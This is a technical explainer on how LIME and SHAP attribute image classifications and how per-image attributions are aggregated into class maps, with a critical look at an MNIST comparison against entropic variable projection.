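# Averaging LIME and SHAP explanations over a dataset: cost, resolution and readability of the resulting importance maps

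## What do LIME and SHAP compute for a single image?

LIME and SHAP are widely used to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Given an image and the model that classified it, each method gives every part of the image a number for how far that part pushed the model towards its answer. To find out what a model relies on in general, people often average these numbers over many images to make a single picture. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, did this for handwritten sevens and found the LIME average poorly resolved and the SHAP average hard to interpret. Both problems come partly from the numbers computed for each image.

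An image classifier is a function that takes in pixel values and returns a score, usually a probability, for each class. To explain a prediction, one picks a class and treats its score as the function's only output, written f(x) for an image x. The explanation depends on the class picked. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, separately explains the three classes to which Google's Inception network gave the highest probabilities for one photograph, "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The three explanations highlight different parts of the photograph.

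An attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature, such as a pixel, contributed to one output of a model. It is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it. The attributions for one prediction make up a local explanation, while a global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset or all possible inputs. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, add a level in between for cohorts, or subgroups of the data. An average over all the sevens in a test set would be a cohort explanation. Bachoc and colleagues use "global" for any explanation that covers a whole test set. LIME and SHAP are local methods, designed for single predictions.

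The sevens come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, each labelled with a digit from 0 to 9. Every image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 features if each pixel counts as one. Pixel values run from 0 for background to 255 for full ink. The makers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed its centre of mass in the middle of the grid. As a result, the outer edge of an MNIST image is mostly empty, and the strokes of different sevens fall in roughly the same region.

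### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is "model-agnostic" because it only needs to give the model inputs and read the outputs, without access to the model's internals. A model too complicated to describe everywhere may still behave roughly like a simple one near a given image. LIME fits that simple model and reports its coefficients.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the public software does by default:

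1. It cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels that LIME treats as one feature each. An algorithm called quickshift does the cutting, grouping pixels by colour and position. A photograph may yield around a hundred patches.
2. It makes 1,000 altered copies of the image. For each copy it flips a fair coin for every superpixel and either leaves the patch alone or switches it off, by painting it over with the patch's own mean colour. The user can choose a fixed colour instead.
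3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score of the chosen class.
4. It weights each copy by closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/2ν²), where ν is 0.25 and D is one minus the square root of the share of patches still on.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the score from the pattern of patches left on. Each patch's coefficient is its attribution.

The neighbourhood in step 4 is wider than the word "local" suggests. The formula gives the untouched image a weight of 1, a copy with a tenth of its patches off about 0.98, and a copy with half of them off 0.50. The weight falls to about 0.02 only when nine tenths are off. Fair coin flips decide which patches are off, so nearly every copy LIME learns from is missing about half the image.

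Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here z' is a string of ones and zeros recording which patches are on, z is the altered image, and π is the weight. G is the family of simple models, here linear ones. The sum measures how badly the simple model g mimics the classifier f on the altered copies. The last term, Ω, penalises complicated explanations. In the 2016 paper it sets a hard limit of K patches with non-zero coefficients (ten for the guitar photograph). The method in that paper approximates the solution by choosing K patches with the Lasso, a regression method that drives most coefficients to zero, and then refitting those K by least squares. The default software, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe it, uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients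 but does not zero them out. Every patch therefore gets a coefficient, but the user typically sees only the five patches with the largest positive ones.

Garreau and Mardaoui derive an exact but complicated expression for a patch's coefficient. When all copies count equally, it simplifies to the model's average score over copies where the patch is on, minus its average score over copies where the patch is off.

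Default LIME therefore cannot detect when a classifier relies on part of an image being blank, as it may with MNIST digits. Painting a patch of blank background with its mean colour leaves the image unchanged, so the patch's coefficient will be near zero. Yet the classifier may depend heavily on that area being blank, since ink there could turn the seven into some other digit.

### SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players who contributed to it. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output.

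To apply Shapley's answer one needs to know what the model would output if it had only some of the features. The rule that supplies this is the value function, v(S), where S is the set of features that are known. Most classifiers cannot run on an image with pixels missing, so something has to fill the gaps. The baseline is whatever stands in for the absent features: zeros, say, or a uniform grey, or pixels taken from other images. With d features in all, the SHAP value of feature i is

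$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the full set of features and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Start from the baseline and reveal the features one at a time in random order. When feature i appears, note how much the output moves. The SHAP value is the average of that movement over all possible orders, and the fraction in the formula is just the probability that the features in S are the ones revealed before i.

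Take a toy image with two pixels, both inked, and a blank baseline. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for "seven":

| Pixels revealed | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 0.1 |
| Pixel 1 only | 0.3 |
| Pixel 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both (the real image) | 0.9 |

There are two orders. If pixel 1 comes first, it adds 0.2 and pixel 2 then adds 0.6. If pixel 2 comes first, it adds 0.1 and pixel 1 then adds 0.7. Pixel 1 therefore gets (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45, and pixel 2 gets (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. The two values sum to 0.80, which is the real output of 0.9 minus the baseline output of 0.1. The values always sum to this difference because the contributions in each order do, and averaging over the orders preserves the total.

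Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and add two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its attribution does not fall. They prove that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

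The proof takes the value function as given, but people disagree about which one to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish three common choices in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The first fills in the missing features from a single reference image. The second, the marginal value function, fills them in from many reference images in turn and averages the outputs. The third, the conditional value function, averages only over inputs that agree with the known features, so that the filled-in pixels fit the visible ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the third, but in practice they approximate it by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the second. The standard software, the SHAP package, does the same. According to its documentation, the user can supply a set of background samples, and the program uses them to mask the hidden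 features and averages the model's outputs. Neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit are far from independent, so many of the images that the classifier has to score combine parts of two digits into a shape that nobody would write.

Sarpong and Commey use a small example to show how much the baseline matters. The model is the product of two pixels, f = x₁x₂, and both equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each pixel gets an attribution of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the attributions are 0 and 1, because the first pixel already equals its baseline value and only the second can change the output. (They work the second case with another method, Integrated Gradients, but Shapley's formula gives the same answer.) On MNIST, a blank baseline gives every background pixel a SHAP value of exactly zero, much as default LIME gives blank patches almost nothing. A baseline drawn from other digits can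 have ink where the seven has none, so the empty space beside the stroke can also receive credit.

### KernelSHAP

Computing exact SHAP values requires the model's output for every possible subset of features. Each feature is either in or out, so d features have 2^d subsets, which is 4 for two pixels and about a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around twenty features. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image have about 10^236 subsets.

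Lundberg and Lee's way round this is KernelSHAP, a sampling algorithm that estimates SHAP values for any model by weighted linear regression. They noticed that LIME's optimisation problem has the Shapley values as its solution if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's closeness weight with

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

This weight is largest for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. LIME's weights instead rise as more of the image is left on. The Shapley weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so in practice the fitted line must pass exactly through the baseline output and the real output.

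*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes the sampling version, which draws subsets with probability proportional to the weight, evaluates v on each, and solves a least-squares problem whose coefficients must sum to the real output minus the baseline output. This constraint holds exactly however few subsets the algorithm draws, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate. By default, the SHAP package re-evaluates the model 2d + 2,048 times per prediction, or 3,616 times for an MNIST image with every pixel as a feature.

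### Patches, scales and noise

LIME usually scores patches, while SHAP can readily score single pixels, but this difference is mostly a convention. When Lundberg and Lee compared the two on an MNIST network, they changed LIME so that each pixel of the digit was its own segment, and gave both methods 50,000 samples. They then used each method's signed attributions to choose a fifth of the pixels to erase, aiming to change the network's prediction from 8 to 3. This required knowing which pixels support 8 and count against 3.

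LIME and SHAP also put their numbers on different scales. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on an MNIST digit, replacing hidden superpixels with zeros, with an artificial model that outputs 1 if a certain set of pixels are all lit and 0 otherwise. If those pixels are spread over p superpixels, LIME gives each superpixel a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). Shapley's formula would give each 1/p, since all are equally necessary and the total has to be 1. With four superpixels, LIME gives each about 0.125, for a total of 0.5, and SHAP gives each 0.25. I would not call either answer wrong, but LIME's is awkward to average because the same stroke, equally decisive for the model, gets a smaller total in an image where quickshift cut it into more pieces.

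When either method relies on random sampling, two runs on the same image give somewhat different numbers. Garreau and Mardaoui repeated their MNIST explanations five times and found that the coefficients varied around the values their theory predicted. They also prove that this variation shrinks toward zero as the number of altered copies grows. Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP 250 times on a single prediction from a dataset of census incomes and found that nearly all of its error came from variation between runs rather than systematic bias. For a closely related estimator, they show that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Averaging over many images should remove much of this noise, but not the effect of a baseline, which shifts every image's numbers in the same direction.

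## How are single-image explanations combined into one map for a class?

To see which pixels a classifier relies on to recognize the digit 7, people explain many images of 7s one at a time, then combine the attributions at each pixel position into a single score. The resulting picture is a class map, and the formula used to combine the attributions is the aggregation rule. People loosely call this "averaging", but several rules are in use, and the choice of rule can change which pixels score highest.

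### From a pile of images to a grid of scores

The images for a class's map can be chosen by their true label or by the label the model predicted. Bachoc and colleagues used the true label, taking every MNIST test image of a seven, while *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) used the predicted label. The two sets differ only in the images the model misclassified. A map built on true labels includes sevens that the model classified as ones and leaves out ones that it classified as sevens. It shows how the model treats sevens, whereas a map built on predicted labels shows what leads the model to predict "seven". On MNIST the choice hardly matters, since both teams' networks classified about 99% of test images correctly, but with a classifier that is wrong a third of the time, the two maps could look quite different.

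The next choice is which class score to explain. For a map of sevens, the natural choice is the score for "seven" in every image, which Bachoc and colleagues explained. Explaining the score for "one" on the same sevens would instead show which parts of a seven count against its being a one. Mixing the two in one map is a mistake, because a pixel that adds 0.2 to "seven" and a pixel that adds 0.2 to "one" would look the same.

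LIME or KernelSHAP then gives each feature an attribution. If the features are single pixels, every position in the grid has its own value, but a superpixel has one value for many positions. The simplest approach is to copy that value to each position, so a patch of 30 pixels with a coefficient of 0.3 puts 0.3 at all 30 positions. The map then shows how important the patch over each position was, but the patch's pixels add up to 9 instead of 0.3. Dividing the coefficient among the pixels gives each one 0.01 and preserves the total, but makes a large patch look fainter than an equally important small one.

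The last step is to apply the aggregation rule and plot the result. The map needs two colours if the rule keeps the signs, such as red for positive values and blue for negative ones, and only one if it drops them. Aggregating position by position also requires alignment, meaning that a given pixel position shows the same thing in every image. MNIST's centred digits roughly meet this condition. In photographs of dogs, the same position may show an ear in one picture and grass in the next, and no aggregation rule can correct for that.

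### The rules

Write $a_{ki}$ for the attribution of pixel i in image k, and n for the number of images. The signed mean is the plain average, in which positive and negative values can cancel:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_{ki}$$

The mean absolute value drops the signs first, so nothing cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |a_{ki}|$$

The mean absolute value is the usual way to summarise SHAP values and the default in the SHAP package. The documentation for the package's *bar plot* defines a feature's global importance as this mean over the samples the user supplies. The same function can draw separate bars for subgroups, such as men and women in a census dataset, which is the tabular counterpart of a class map. The *heatmap plot* has the same default but lets the user substitute another rule, such as each feature's largest absolute value. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson,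 Caruana and colleagues call such scores "makeshift" global attributions.

A similar summary is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared attribution, which gives large attributions more influence. *CIMLA* (2023), a method for inferring how causal networks differ, uses it because in a linear model it gives the size of each feature's coefficient. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of feature i is its coefficient $w_i$ times the feature's distance from its mean. The root mean square of those values is the size of $w_i$ if every feature has been rescaled to a variance of 1.

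The original LIME paper has a score of its own, for a different purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to show people a few well-chosen explanations instead of one summary. Their procedure, submodular pick, explains every example in a dataset and scores each feature by

$$I_i = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} |a_{ki}|}$$

Submodular pick then selects examples one at a time, up to the number a person is willing to read. At each step it takes the example whose features add the most importance not yet covered, so a near-copy of an explanation already chosen adds nothing. Finding the best selection is computationally intractable, but this step-by-step method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage. The method uses the importance scores only to choose examples. In one experiment, crowd workers read explanations of six documents to judge which of two text classifiers was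 better. They identified the better classifier more often when the documents were chosen by submodular pick than when they were chosen at random.

Ahern and colleagues mistakenly describe this score as an L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. In the LIME paper, both the text and the algorithm use the square root of the sum of absolute values. The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose that over three images one pixel gets attributions of 0.5, 0 and 0, and another gets 0.2 each time. The LIME paper's formula gives 0.71 and 0.77, which puts the second pixel ahead, while the L2 norm gives 0.50 and 0.35, which puts the first ahead. Ahern and colleagues give the L2 version as the formula behind the maps labelled "LIME" in their comparisons, so those maps are not quite what Ribeiro and colleagues proposed.

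Ribeiro and colleagues give a formula for their score for text, where a word is the same feature in every document, but not for images. They write that a score for images would have to measure something comparable across the superpixels of different images. They suggest colour histograms or other properties of the superpixels, and leave the matter to future work. Other people therefore extended the method when they averaged LIME's superpixel coefficients by pixel position.

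The rule that Ahern and colleagues put forward themselves is NormLIME:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k:\,a_{ki}\neq 0} \frac{|a_{ki}|}{\sum_j |a_{kj}|}\;|a_{ki}|$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of images in which pixel i has a non-zero attribution. The fraction is the pixel's share of all the attribution in that image, so a pixel scores highly only if its attributions are large both in absolute terms and relative to the rest of the image. The class-specific version applies the same formula only to images that the model assigned to one class. For their MNIST class maps, Ahern and colleagues displayed only pixels that counted in favour of the digit. Because the formula uses absolute values, this filter has to rely on the signs of the original weights. They support the rule with a user study and a test in which they retrained the network on fewer pixels.

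### One example under every rule

Take three images of two pixels each, with attributions (0.4, 0.1), (−0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1).

| Rule | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.37 | 0.10 | 3.7 |
| Root mean square | 0.37 | 0.10 | 3.7 |
| Submodular pick's score | 1.05 | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| NormLIME | 0.29 | 0.02 | 13 |

NormLIME multiplies each pixel's weight by its share of the image's total weight. In the first image, pixel 1 has 0.4 of a total of 0.5, a share of 0.8, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. It contributes the same amount in the second image and 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 in the third. The average of the three is 0.29.

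The signed mean gives the same score to a pixel that pushes strongly in both directions and a pixel that always pushes weakly in the same direction. In real images of sevens, the first pixel might lie on the crossbar that some people draw through the stem, so it would matter in every image but count towards a seven in some and against it in others. The signed mean obscures that importance, while the other rules don't show that the pixel's effect changes direction. NormLIME also increases the contrast between the two pixels from under 4 to 1 to over 13 to 1, because its formula in effect squares each attribution. Some of the crispness of a NormLIME map therefore comes from the formula rather than from how unequally the model relies on the pixels.

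### What the signed mean of SHAP values measures

For SHAP, the signed mean has an exact meaning. Each image k has its own value function $v_k(S)$, the score the model gives when it knows only the pixels in S. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, list linearity among the properties that single out the Shapley values. If one game is a weighted sum of other games, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. The formula for SHAP values shows why: v enters it only through differences, and the formula multiplies those differences by fixed weights and adds them up. Averaging over images is a weighted sum with weights of 1/n, so

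$$M_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_i(v_k) = \phi_i(\bar v), \qquad \bar v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k(S)$$

Averaging the Shapley values from individual images gives the Shapley values for the images' average score. Suppose all the sevens are hidden behind the baseline, and pixel positions are then revealed one at a time, in random order, in every image at once. The signed mean at a position is the change in the average score for "seven" when that position is revealed, averaged over all orders.

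Shapley values always sum to the final output minus the starting output, so the class map has a known total as well:

$$\sum_i M_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_k) - \bar v(\varnothing)$$

The left side is the sum of all pixel values in the map. The right side is the model's mean score on the sevens minus its mean score on the baseline alone. In the example above, the attributions sum to 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4 in the three images. These sums average 0.2, which is also the sum of the two signed means.

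*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) defines "global Shapley values" as this average, taken over a whole labelled dataset, where each example's explanation is for the score of its true class. The global values add up to the difference between two accuracies. The first is the accuracy the model would have if it drew its answers at random according to its predicted probabilities. The second is the accuracy it would have if it also made each prediction from some other, randomly drawn example. Each feature's value is its share of that difference. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) changes how the missing features are filled in but keeps the same sum rule, since the derivation works for any value function. The global method SAGE, from Covert and colleagues, applies the same linearity to the model's loss instead of its output.

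A linear model shows what such a map would look like. Its SHAP value for a pixel is the coefficient times the pixel's distance from its mean in the background data. Averaged over the sevens, that becomes

$$M_i = w_i\,(\text{mean ink at } i \text{ in sevens} - \text{mean ink at } i \text{ in the background images})$$

If the background consists of all ten digits, a linear model's class map for seven is the average seven minus the average digit, with each pixel multiplied by the model's coefficient. But if one averages over the same images that serve as background, every pixel in the map is zero, however heavily the model relies on it. With a non-linear model, individual pixels can be non-zero, but they still sum to zero. The signed mean can therefore describe one class against a background of all classes, but it's a poor measure of how much a feature matters across a whole dataset when the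 same score is explained for every image. That is a good reason for the SHAP package to use absolute values by default.

With absolute values, though, the derivation above fails at its first step, because the absolute value of a sum is generally not the sum of the absolute values. In the example, the mean absolute values add up to 0.47, while the average score rose by only 0.2. The 0.47 is the average amount of attribution per image, regardless of direction, and it doesn't correspond to any change in the model's output. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) observe in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that scientists widely use these averages to rank and select features, even though the practice "lacks any theoretical guarantees".

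Sampling noise also affects the two rules differently. Suppose the model ignores a pixel, so its true SHAP value is always zero, but KernelSHAP's estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 1,000 images, the errors largely cancel in the signed mean, leaving a typical error of about 0.002. They cannot cancel in the mean absolute value, so the pixel gets a score of about 0.04 no matter how many images are averaged. Only taking more samples per image lowers that score.

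### Why LIME averages lack this meaning

The derivation requires every image to have the same features, because otherwise the average value function is undefined. With SHAP on single pixels, "pixel 300" is the same position in every image of a seven. LIME's default settings divide each image into its own patches, called superpixels. Patch 7 may be the top stroke in one image and an empty corner in another, so a set of patches in one image has no counterpart in the next.

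Spreading the coefficients over the pixel grid makes it possible to add them up, but it does not give the sum a meaning. The value at each pixel is the average coefficient of the patches that covered it, which vary in size. LIME hid a whole patch containing the pixel, and a different patch in each image, so the average does not measure the effect of hiding that pixel alone in every image of a seven.

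If every image were cut along one shared grid and put through the same on-off patterns, the average of the LIME coefficients would equal the coefficients LIME would fit to the average score. This is because LIME's closeness weights depend only on how many patches are off, and the coefficients of a ridge regression are linear in the scores it fits. A step that selects a few patches for each image, like the Lasso step in the 2016 paper, would break this equality. Even with a shared grid, the map would have no known total, because LIME's coefficients do not generally sum to the difference between the model's output for the full image and its output with every patch hidden, and averaging them does not change that.

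### Which rule ranks features best?

These derivations show what a rule measures, but they don't settle which one best identifies the features that drive a model's predictions. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested this for LIME on text, under the name GALE. They compared submodular pick's score with two alternatives. One, average importance, adds up a word's absolute attributions and divides by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero attribution. The other, homogeneity-weighted importance, favours words that matter for one class in particular. It starts by computing the submodular-pick score of word j separately for each class c, and turns the results into shares $p_{cj}$ that sum to 1. It then measures how widely the shares are spread, using Shannon entropy, and shrinks the overall score accordingly:

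$$H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}, \qquad I^{H}_j = \left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right) I_j$$

The word with the most concentrated attributions keeps its full score, and the word with the most evenly spread ones drops to zero.

They trained one network to classify review sentences as positive or negative and another to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. For each rule, they removed words from every test document one at a time, from the highest overall rank down, up to 20 words for reviews and 50 for posts. After each removal, they recorded how far the probability of the predicted class had fallen. A good ranking should make that probability fall steeply at the start.

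Removing words in order of submodular pick's score did only slightly better than removing them at random, and the first few removals did no better. Its top words included common words and punctuation marks. The other two rules clearly beat it. Average importance did slightly better than homogeneity weighting on the reviews, while homogeneity weighting led by a larger margin on the 20 topics. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that with many classes, an average dilutes the importance of a word that matters for only a few of them. Submodular pick's score does poorly because it sums attributions, so a word like "the", which appears almost everywhere, accumulates enough tiny attributions to outrank words that matter. The square root in the score has no effect on the ranking, since taking a root never changes the order of the features.

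*Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas* (Zokaitytė, 2025), a newer master's thesis on aggregated LIME, compared the methods on tables of data instead of text. The datasets covered diabetes risk, credit risk and seven types of forest cover. For each one, Zokaitytė explained a logistic regression and a model built from boosted decision trees. The coefficients of a logistic regression show directly how much each feature counts, so she could check the rankings against a known answer. On the diabetes data, average importance came closest to the true distribution, with a divergence of 0.037 (0 is a perfect match), compared with 0.055 for NormLIME and 0.207 for homogeneity weighting. Average importance also beat both on the other two datasets.

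Zokaitytė also ran removal tests, and the results fit the pattern in GALE. Of the three rules, removing the features chosen by homogeneity weighting did the most damage on the seven-class forest data and the least on the two-class diabetes data. I would not rely too heavily on these tests, because for the logistic regression on forest cover, removing features at random did more damage than following any of the three rules (0.516 on her measure, against 0.484 for homogeneity weighting). She also tried giving more weight to explanations in which LIME's linear model fitted well, which lowered the diabetes divergence from 0.037 to 0.034 and made little difference elsewhere.

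Words and table columns mean the same thing in every example, and neither study tested images. On MNIST the problem with common words largely disappears. If every pixel has a non-zero attribution in every image, submodular pick's score, average importance and the mean absolute value all produce the same ranking. When many attributions are exactly zero, as with SHAP values and a blank baseline, dividing by the number of non-zero cases can make a rarely used pixel look important. Suppose one of a thousand sevens has a stray mark at some position, with an attribution of 0.3, and the position is blank in the other 999. Its mean absolute value is 0.0003, but its average importance is 0.3, which could make it as bright on the map as the stroke of the seven. NormLIME divides in the same way, although it also multiplies by the pixel's share of the attribution in that one image.

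Homogeneity weighting applies more naturally to images. It would dim the pixels that matter for many digits, but not those that distinguish sevens from other digits. But even a map of the sevens alone would then require explanations for images of all ten digits.

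## What happened when LIME and SHAP were averaged over MNIST's sevens?

Bachoc and colleagues averaged LIME and SHAP over the sevens to compare the two methods with their own global method, entropic variable projection. They trained a convolutional neural network, a type common for images, that classified more than 99% of MNIST's test images correctly. They took the design from the documentation of Keras, a library for building neural networks. Ethik AI's *MNIST digit classification*, a notebook on the website for the team's software, shows two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, a pooling step that halves the grid, a layer of 128 units and one output per digit.

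They then ran the LIME and SHAP packages on every test image of a seven and averaged each pixel's contribution to the prediction "seven". LIME took about 7 hours and SHAP about 10, while entropic variable projection took about 9 seconds. They judged the averaged LIME map to have lower resolution than their own map, and the averaged SHAP map to be harder to interpret.

The team later revised the paper as *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection*, which a journal published in 2023. The revision keeps the same hours and both judgements, but adds that LIME's and SHAP's explanations of a single seven are not easy to interpret either, so averaging may not be the only problem. It also describes local and global explanations as complementary, because someone affected by a decision cares about their own case, while someone studying the algorithm cannot read an explanation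 for every individual.

### How entropic variable projection works

LIME and SHAP alter an image and record how the model's output changes. Entropic variable projection changes how much each image counts without altering it. Ethik AI's *How It Works* compares this to loading a die, which raises the average roll by making sixes come up more often rather than by painting a seven on a face.

For MNIST, the steps are:

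1. Run the network once on all 10,000 test images and store the predicted digits.
2. Choose a pixel, and set a low and a high target for its average ink. The low target is the pixel's 5% quantile, the value that about 5% of the images fall at or below. The high target is its 95% quantile.
3. For each target, find weights for the images that bring the pixel's weighted average to the target while keeping the weighted test set as close as possible to the original.
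4. Under each set of weights, work out what share of the images the network classifies as each digit.
5. Subtract the share at the low target from the share at the high target. The result is the pixel's value in that digit's map.
6. Repeat for the other 783 pixels.

A value of 0.15 in the map for seven means the network's share of "seven" predictions is 15 percentage points higher at the pixel's high target than at its low one. The ten shares always sum to 1, so a pixel's values across the ten maps sum to zero.

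"As close as possible" in step 3 refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Write $\lambda_i$ for the weight of image i, scaled so that the weights average 1. The divergence from the original test set is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

It is zero when every weight is 1, and grows as the weights become more unequal. Minimising it with the pixel's average fixed at a target t makes the logarithm of each weight a straight-line function of the pixel's ink $x_i$, so

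$$\lambda_i=\frac{e^{\xi x_i}}{Z(\xi)},\qquad Z(\xi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{\xi x_k}$$

The only remaining unknown is ξ. A positive ξ gives more weight to images with ink at the pixel, and a negative ξ gives them less. The right value minimises $H(\xi)=\log Z(\xi)-\xi t$. The slope of H is the weighted average ink minus the target t, so the average equals the target at the minimum. H is strictly convex, so it has no other minimum where an optimiser could get stuck.

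The same weights can also show how a classifier's accuracy changes with the average value of a feature. In Ethik AI's census example, a classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When the weights bring the average age to 30, the classifier's mean predicted probability of a high income is about 16% and its accuracy is 91%. At an average age of 45, the figures are 27% and 87%. An average of LIME or SHAP attributions for a class score would not show that the classifier makes more mistakes on an older population.

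### Why it takes seconds

The method solves one small optimisation problem per pixel and target. Each step goes through the n images once, so the computing time for p pixels grows in proportion to n times p, or O(np). The network does not have to run again, because reweighting creates no new images. LIME, by contrast, runs the network 1,000 times per image by default.

The team timed the method on synthetic data with 21 targets per variable. The paper's timings are slower than those in a talk from March 2020, Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2020), in *Global explanation of machine learning with sensitivity analysis*:

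| Variables | Observations | Seconds in the paper | Seconds in the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 7.79 | 4.28 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 82.5 | 38.5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 7.93 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 86.0 | 12.3 |

The paper's times rise almost exactly in proportion to both numbers. They also fit the MNIST result. Scaling the third row down to 784 pixels and the 3 targets the authors say they use for images gives 9.2 seconds.

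In its largest test, the revised paper applies the method to CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with 12,288 colour values per image. At the MNIST rate this would take about 47 minutes, but the authors report about three and don't explain the difference. The network predicted whether the people who labelled the photographs had called a face attractive. The authors conclude from the maps that it gave more weight to hair in men and to the outline of the face in women.

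### How fair is the comparison?

The timings understate the gap in one respect, because the 9-second run produced maps for all ten digits, while the hours-long LIME and SHAP runs each produced a map for only one. The test set contains 1,028 sevens, so LIME spent about 25 seconds on each and SHAP about 35. At that pace, explaining all 10,000 images would take about 68 hours with LIME and 97 with SHAP.

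However, the 9 seconds probably leave out the time to run the network on the test images, because Ethik AI's notebook loads stored predictions, with a comment that training and prediction take a long time. The paper also names the laptop that ran its own method but not the machine that ran LIME and SHAP. It does not report how many samples either method drew, how LIME divided the images into superpixels, what baseline SHAP used, or which of the SHAP package's algorithms was run. All of these can change the running time, and most can change the map.

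Missing details are unlikely to overturn the result on speed. Even with a tenth as many samples and a machine ten times faster, LIME would have needed about four minutes for one digit.

The judgements about readability have much weaker support, resting on a single figure and one sentence of commentary. The paper includes no measurement of resolution and no test in which people read the maps. LIME's superpixels are a likely cause of the blur, but the size of the patches is unknown without the settings. A finer division of the image, or a different baseline for SHAP, might have produced a better picture.

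The methods also used different images. The LIME and SHAP averages cover only sevens and show what raises the score for "seven" on those images. Entropic variable projection compares sevens with all the other digits. Its map would be nearly blank if it were run on the sevens alone, because the network classifies almost all of them as sevens however they are weighted.

### How much does the map depend on the network?

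Entropic variable projection uses no information about the network except its stored predictions. It therefore produces identical maps for two networks that classify every test image alike, even if they rely on different parts of the digits. Bachoc and colleagues present this as an advantage for auditing, since an auditor needs the predictions but not the model. But it is a serious limitation for finding out which parts of an image a network relies on.

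The formula for the weights shows how little of the network enters the map. Let $P_7$ be the weighted share of images that the network classifies as sevens. For a small shift in a pixel's average ink, that share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dP_7}{dt}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,\text{predicted seven})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=p_7\,\frac{\bar{x}_7-\bar{x}}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

Here $p_7$ is the unweighted share of images predicted to be sevens, $\bar{x}_7$ is the average ink at the pixel in those images, and $\bar{x}$ is the average ink there over all images. If a pixel is always either blank or fully inked, the rate is the same for shifts of any size.

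The entropic variable projection map is roughly the average seven minus the average digit, with the difference at each pixel divided by that pixel's variance. The averaged SHAP map of a linear model contains the same difference if the background consists of all ten digits, but multiplies it by the model's coefficient for the pixel. Entropic variable projection has no such coefficient and uses the network only to determine which images count as sevens.

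This network's predictions differ from the true labels on fewer than 100 of the 10,000 test images, so replacing the predictions with the labels would give almost the same map without using the network. That probably helps explain why the map is easy to read, because it mostly shows where people put ink when they write a seven instead of another digit.

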